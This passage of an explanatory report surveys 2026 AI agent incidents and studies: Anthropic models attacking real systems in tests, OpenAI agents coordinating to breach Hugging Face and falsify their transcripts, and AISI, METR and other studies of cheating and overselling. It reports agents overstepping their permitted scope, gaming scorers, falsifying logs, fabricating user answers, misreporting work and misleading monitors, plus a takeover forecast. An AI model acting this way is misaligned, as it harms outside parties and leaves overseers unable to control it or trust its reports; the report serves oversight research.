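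Anthropic warned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence. But the company said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, since only the newest of the three stopped.

Anthropic's later experiments weakened that interpretation. It reran the research model from the point where the model had recognised the real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. The original decision to stop may have been luck. A model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, but only if those chances are fairly independent, and Anthropic doesn't know whether they are.

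In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its July search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to abandon it failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried seven more times before it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these four.

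| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained control of a machine and read personal information | Almost always assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Obtained credentials and user data, and deleted an account | Recognised that it was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Ran malicious code on 15 systems and entered a company's database | Considered the possibility, then dismissed it |
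| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's system | Eventually recognised that it was real and stopped |

The broken exit command may have mattered a great deal. When Anthropic reran the research model with instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Testers can apparently prevent some attacks with very little effort by letting agents admit failure without penalty.

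### Anthropic's change of view

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The company had told its models something false and thought their mistake was arguably reasonable. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also presented the disclosure mainly as a question of how AI companies secure their test environments. Even in July, Anthropic admitted that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model had believed.

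By September, Anthropic still said that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, but it no longer thought that this explained the models' conduct. It regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It now saw two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

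The best evidence of bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgement following only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but something about the preceding work stopped it.

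Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the package went online, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. This is some reason to doubt the model's candour, although Anthropic stresses that the wording of such questions affects the answers.

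Anthropic also tested whether a more accurate belief would have changed the model's actions. It edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then let the model continue from just before it committed to the plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it took actions outside the test about as often as before. One unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. This suggests that it made some difference to Mythos 5 whether its target was real, but that the model needed near certainty before it would stop.

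Reminders became less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic told the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. An instruction at the start of an hours-long task may therefore offer much less protection than the same instruction just before a dangerous step.

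Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

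Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, these tools produced some indication that the environment was real. Their output can be false, and the company treats this as weak evidence. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

### Monitoring and newer models

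Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor an agent. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which uses another AI model to review transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's recorded reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. Monitors probably need to assess an agent's actions both with and without the agent's explanation of them.

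According to Anthropic's tests, the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the original incidents. Since the incidents, Anthropic has introduced live monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It described these monitors on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has also set requirements for outside companies that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

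Anthropic then built simulated capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs, but Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful acts and its automated tester tried to provoke them. The newer models acted harmfully only when they had concluded that the situation was fake, so these results can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

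Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it now believes that leaving out one kind of training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It had trained two versions of the model. One had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and its safety results were only slightly worse. In a later experiment, a version with more training on impossible tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

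### Independent review

Irregular helped Anthropic review the transcripts and began its own investigation. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

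METR did publish a different review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's August risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed parts of it, but made no redactions. Outsiders can check the package's history in PyPI's records and read the full 1,022-page Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has released. The transcripts of the other incidents are not public, so what is known about those models' reasoning comes from Anthropic.

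## Falsified records and coordination among agents: the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another worked together, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, and nearly a hundred falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The incident prompted Anthropic's search, but Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its own incidents had worked together.

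Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day, 26 August.

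### How isolated agents found one another

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to retrieve the flag by exploiting that flaw. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. However, many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve through the given flaw. According to OpenAI, there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

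From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access, but all of them could install software from the same internal store. They discovered that they could leave text there for other agents to read.

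The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible. On the evening of 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its recorded reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

OpenAI's agents had done this before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Later that month, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and decided that they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed testing even though the people in charge of the response had not understood what the messages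 meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

Training had probably encouraged the agents to communicate without authorisation. OpenAI teaches its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. OpenAI believes the models had generalised from the permitted collaboration.

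### Why the agents wanted false records

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to generate the flags without exploiting anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. From then on, the agents could produce the correct answer to any task, including the impossible ones.

The agents didn't think this would be enough. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read each agent's transcript to check that the flag had come from the named flaw. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already showed a flag obtained another way. They expected the scorer to disqualify it even if it later staged a convincing capture.

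An agent therefore needed a record that made its flag look legitimate, and a poisoned agent also needed to remove the true one. The agents pursued three approaches: replacing the programs they had to attack with easier versions, interfering with the scorer, and altering their transcripts. Knowing how the scorer worked would make all three easier. Hugging Face hosts datasets from tests like this one, and the agents hoped to find details of the scorer there.

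The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test was graded only on whether the flag was correct, so they could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks without breaking into another company.

In early coverage in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR and Redwood later told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that the agents already knew how to generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to trick the scorer. To find out why agents took part, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

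| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

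The model classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Fortune's first account was therefore incomplete but not baseless. In August, OpenAI still described the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, although it also explained the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

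### The intrusion

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make one of Hugging Face's servers disclose private files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon took part.

By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

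OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It discovered this while investigating an alert about its own systems, which the agents had gone on to attack.

### What the agents did to their transcripts

At least 20% of the agents studied expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some kinds of interference with the scorer.

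At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that an agent falsified. At least 30 agents had done this by the end of 9 July, and others improved on the method over the following days. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot, and none was used to fake the capture of a flag.

The true number is probably somewhat higher. The AI model that searched the transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. More careful falsification would also be harder to detect. The investigators looked for it and found none, and they argue that if agents had used much more sophisticated methods, some moderately sophisticated cases should have turned up too.

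Many poisoned agents also edited or deleted existing logs that they could reach, although they usually recognised that a scorer would rely on other copies. Up to 13 July, the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the real transcripts after the fact. They could not rule it out for the following week, when agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

This was evidence concealment, but in their recorded reasoning the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents never gave fooling a person as their reason for altering a transcript. They also discussed the cheating openly in their reasoning, so anyone who read it would have found them out.

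A search for attempts to deceive people turned up only a few weak examples. In one of the strongest, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as a temporary diagnostic. Agents reasoned much more often about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step.

The agents showed little sign of trying to deceive people, which is somewhat reassuring, but that does not make their records more reliable. People use the same transcripts to find out what an agent did, so a false entry written for a scorer can mislead them too. An agent that has learned to falsify its records for a scorer could also use the same technique to deceive people deliberately.

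OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read logs other than those transcripts. Otherwise, OpenAI missed falsified entries that the visiting researchers found.

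### Division of labour

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent became the most important organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. More than 15% of its assignments concerned altering transcripts. The agents that received them often delegated work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with this organiser.

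The agents developed rules as they went along. An agent could claim ownership of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents sent 429 signed messages in all. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work.

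Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. The clearest examples are experiments that would probably end the run of the agent that performed them. A lone agent has no reason to try such an experiment because it could not use the result afterwards, but in the group, other agents could learn from the result on the board.

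This led to pressure on agents to sacrifice their own tasks. The main organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. When one agent that had promised to take part in an experiment tried to delay, another told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent did an "emotional check" in its reasoning, which came out against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators aren't certain that it did. An agent with a very large budget received the instruction "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW" and eventually agreed. In an earlier case, a volunteer announced its experiment and never posted again, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

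Some agents helped without any pressure, sharing discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. The investigators noticed no agents that only took advantage of the others' work. But the agent that first proposed one kind of self-sacrificing experiment removed its own version minutes before it finished, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

Coordination of this kind undermines the common assumption in security testing that each agent is a separate risk. In AISI's test, agents passed login details to later ones. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents were active at once, and one agent's discovery became available to all of them within minutes. When the agent that started the board ran out of budget, its successor already had its notes, so stopping a single agent would have achieved very little.

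### What the agents knew, and the few that refused

Mythos 5 had concluded that the real internet was part of an exercise, but OpenAI's agents often recognised that they were attacking a real company without permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

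Agents sometimes treated one another's approval as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not allow this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had approved it.

A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that concluded another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity, and decided to stay away from it. OpenAI quotes others, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Some agents set narrower limits. One had gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and did neither, but it kept using stolen credentials to investigate.

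The agents also turned down a chance to use social engineering. One of them had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for the data. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering of a real person. The agent that vetoed it had found the Hugging Face credentials and the way to extract private files, so it apparently saw deceiving a person as more serious than breaking into a company's servers.

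None of the agents reported the attack to a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. They dismissed the idea because it was not their task or because they saw no way to do it, and they did not look for one. The agents that refused to take part therefore protected nobody, since hundreds of others carried on and OpenAI learned nothing from the refusals at the time.

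### How far to trust the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

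Their access improved with each visit. OpenAI estimated that the first set of transcripts they studied in depth, about 285, covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covered a little over 90%. They checked this by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the agents that had written them, and found all but one. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first offered, the public would probably not know about the most important evidence of concealment in the case.

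Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its account of the disguised change to Hugging Face's repository did not make clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. These problems cast more doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people than on the count of falsified transcripts, because a model that adopts other agents' points of view is most likely to go wrong when judging their motives.

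Some critics objected to calling the investigation independent. They argued that OpenAI had controlled what the investigators could see and publish and could decline to invite them back, so the company gained a reputation for openness without fully submitting to scrutiny. Others thought that the team was too small and its remit too narrow, or that nobody should use a model to investigate its own conduct. One critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn, or at least protested, when it became clear that the agents had begun coordinating before the period the investigators could study.

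The investigators had conceded some of this in their report, writing that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that these concerns had influenced their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that Greenblatt was working under contract to METR, so the two organisations did not check each other's work.

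The critics are right about the terms, since an investigator who needs the company's permission to publish is less independent than an air accident investigator. But the report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI and one finding that is hard to reconcile with the company's own account, so OpenAI evidently did not use its powers to remove everything awkward.

OpenAI's documents cover the periods before and after the investigators' window and give much more detail about the security failures. They also include training information that only the company had. But the technical report includes almost none of the agents' own words, and Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents.

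### How serious it was

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its blog post. Its technical report described "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The two descriptions are compatible but suggest different levels of alarm. OpenAI also found that models tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it gave them the instructions and software of its commercial products, and that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran both tests itself after the incident.

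Cotra, writing in a personal capacity shortly after the investigation came out, was far more worried. Six months earlier, the typical known cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from that to a full AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking over an AI company from within. Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside such a company, and could then bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Cotra also feared that there might not be another warning this clear, because the agents had hardly tried to hide from people and could easily have tried harder.

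One reader objected that most of the ways in which AI might seize power would not be available within six months. Cotra then explained the argument more fully, and at least one reader took the six-month forecast to cover only the hidden operation, which might later lead to a takeover. Another reader doubted that "rogue" was the right word for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task and had found that communicating and hiding information helped.

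That second objection describes the July agents well, but the danger remains, because agents that conceal things only when it helps with a task will also conceal them from people who stand in the way. Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance. The comparison behind it is better supported. Earlier cheats lasted as long as one agent's run, whereas these agents kept a project going for days and passed it on as individual runs ended. Cotra's forecast depends most on agents going from fooling a scorer to systematically deceiving the people in charge, and the evidence is weakest for that step. The July agents rarely attempted it, and when one of them proposed to email a stranger, another stopped it.

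## Cheating on tasks and failing to report it

OpenAI's agents broke into another company to pass a test. Most cheating by AI agents is on a much smaller scale. An agent takes a forbidden shortcut and hands in the result without disclosing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. An agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

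The agent overstepped by deleting the file, then misreported by not disclosing the deletion. It could have done either without the other. If it had admitted the deletion, the other team could at least have started rebuilding the file.

### How often models cheat

In July 2026, the same month its test agents attacked the myNetwork project, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of ordinary cheating. The study defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a route the task was not meant to allow. The definition leaves out motive, and AISI says the label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent.

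The tasks were capture-the-flag tests, and each had rules about what the models could attack. No prompt encouraged cheating. An AI monitor read each run, including the model's reasoning and actions, and marked whether the model had tried to cheat at any point.

All five frontier AI models tested by Britain's safety institute cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model did 475 runs.

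| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were only about six runs apart, so the order of the models within each company means little. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

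These rates count attempts to cheat, including failed ones. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any result about a model's abilities, and as far as they know, no successful cheat has inflated a published result. The monitor probably missed some attempts, so AISI treats the rates as minimums.

The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software for answers and attacked systems that were not the target, including the ones they were running on. In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure by running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI said it could have worked against a less secure system. Impossible tasks also preceded some of the worst model behaviour at OpenAI and Anthropic.

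Cheating rates vary widely across tests and models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 security tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the apparent successes. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures aren't comparable with AISI's, because the tasks differ and Kouremetis counted cheating only among successes.

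### Whether models admit it

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models acknowledged what they had done but said it was allowed, and AISI thinks they may have misunderstood the rules, so The Next Web's summary that the models refused to own up is too strong. Users can reject a result if the model tells them it looked up the answer, even if it believed this was permitted, but they lack the information to do so if the model denies it.

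The models' recorded reasoning was not a reliable guide to cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases. The first figure is weak evidence of concealment, because Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes at each step and can write none. The second is more troubling, though a model that never considered the rules would also not mention them in its reasoning.

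In other runs, AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. GPT-5.6 Sol once questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action.

Clearer rules reduced the cheating but did not end it, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the whole explanation. Kouremetis told the models to solve each challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. A stricter version of the prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the cheating also moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

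Unclear rules may therefore explain a good deal of cheating, although some models may have already known the rules and responded only to the threat of failure. Neither explanation accounts for the models that kept cheating after reading a list of what was forbidden.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

AISI's study counts shortcuts, but METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also grades what agents did to hide them. By June 2026, it listed 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR began collecting them for its Frontier Risk Report, a study of the risks from agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report.

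| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 incidents from public documents happened during real use. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR graded each incident for overreach and for deception. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users, discouraging them from looking into a falsehood, or choosing a method because it was less likely to be caught.

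Of the 44 incidents, 25 (57%) involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions sandbox escapes, fabricated results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

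That cheating made the evaluation's main result almost meaningless. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports a time horizon of either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. If nobody had noticed the cheating, the higher figure could have badly misled people about the model's abilities, whether or not the model meant to mislead them.

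The catalogue's 57% rate of deception can't be generalised to all incidents. METR found more than 100 cheated solutions in its own tests but included only the 18 incidents it found most interesting. Anthropic accounts for nearly half of the catalogue, at least partly because it publishes detailed reports of its models' misbehaviour. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Senator Andy Kim raised the same concern at a Senate hearing on AI agents on 30 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

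METR found that no agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, so investigators can no longer assume that agents leave this evidence intact.

METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed in his testimony at the Senate hearing that policymakers need reliable information about what researchers have observed (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Liu reports that Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of the agents' effort to cheat on their tests and hide it.

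This fits METR's finding that agents across the industry, when faced with hard tasks, routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have done so. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### Telling a false report from a mistake

Suppose a programmer's agent reports that all tests pass when one fails. The programmer would see the same report whether the agent misread the results, assumed the tests would pass without running them, or saw the failure and left it out.

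*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real programming sessions, describes a way to separate these cases. An agent oversells if it gives a reasonable user the impression that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports, when it could easily have given an accurate account. An AI judge lists each claim the agent made to the user, then searches the session for the command or output that would support it. A warning such as "let me know if you hit issues" does not excuse an unsupported claim, because a warning has to name the specific thing the agent did not check.

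The study found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions, after a second AI model had challenged each severe verdict by making the best case for the agent. The figure could still include honest mistakes, because the method does not require intent and a case can be severe because of its consequences alone.

The study's examples show how much the assessment of an agent's report depends on the record of its work. One agent reported that 256 tests had passed and 8 had been left out, and the output matched exactly. Another listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the link was on a page that the agent could not open without logging in. It had written the code for the link and seen the update go live, so its claim was a reasonable guess, but it presented the guess as a check. The judge considered this a minor, borderline case of overselling.

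A third agent was supposed to interview its user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The interview tool was broken and returned empty answers to all sixteen questions. The agent made up a choice for each question and saved them as the user's decisions. When the confused user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted making them up.

The study classifies this as fabrication because a mistake requires something to be mistaken about. An agent can misread a log or draw the wrong conclusion from partial output, but an empty reply gave this one no basis for sixteen specific answers. That classification seems right, but it doesn't establish that the agent knew its report was false, because its recorded reasoning also stated, after each empty reply, that the user had made the choice. Someone who trusted that reasoning would call this a bizarre error. The agent's later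 admission doesn't establish that it knew either, since AISI found models' accounts of their own cheating unreliable. The case fits Thomas Carson's broader definition of deception better than the traditional one.

Different kinds of evidence therefore support different conclusions.

| What the record contains | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Ambiguous or partial output that the agent misread | Honest error |
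| No check at all, but a report that the check succeeded | Fabrication, with or without knowledge that the claim was false |
| A clear failure that the agent read and left out of its report | Misleading omission, though carelessness is possible in a long session |
| Reasoning that calls the claim false or unverified, followed by a report that asserts it | Deliberate false statement |
| The same false claim again after the user has corrected it | Deliberate false statement, or an inability to correct the error |

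Investigators can also compare an agent's description of its work with the work itself, which helps when the reasoning is missing or looks innocent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested a newer Anthropic model on tasks that offered shortcuts. The model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Its explanations were so plausible that peralice at first thought the automated grader had wrongly flagged it. But the numbers in its code differed from those it claimed to have used, and the difference changed what the solution did. The tests took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that a model can cheat less often and still misdescribe what it did when it cheats.

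It may never be possible to tell from a single false report whether the agent meant to deceive. Shkolnikov's comparison of different falsehoods would help, since a merely careless agent should sometimes report failures that never happened. The study of programming sessions doesn't allow that comparison, because it looked only for claims that were too favourable.

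## Blackmail and unrequested hacking in simulated workplaces

Experiments can reveal more about why an agent deceives than a single incident can, because researchers can run the same situation many times and change one detail to see whether the behaviour changes. Several groups have done this by inventing a company, giving an agent an ordinary job there and introducing an obstacle.

### Two demonstrations from 2023

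The first well-known cases were demonstrations with little experimental control. In one, GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, that it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals, which ran the test, included a lightly redacted transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, so readers can see how much help the model had.

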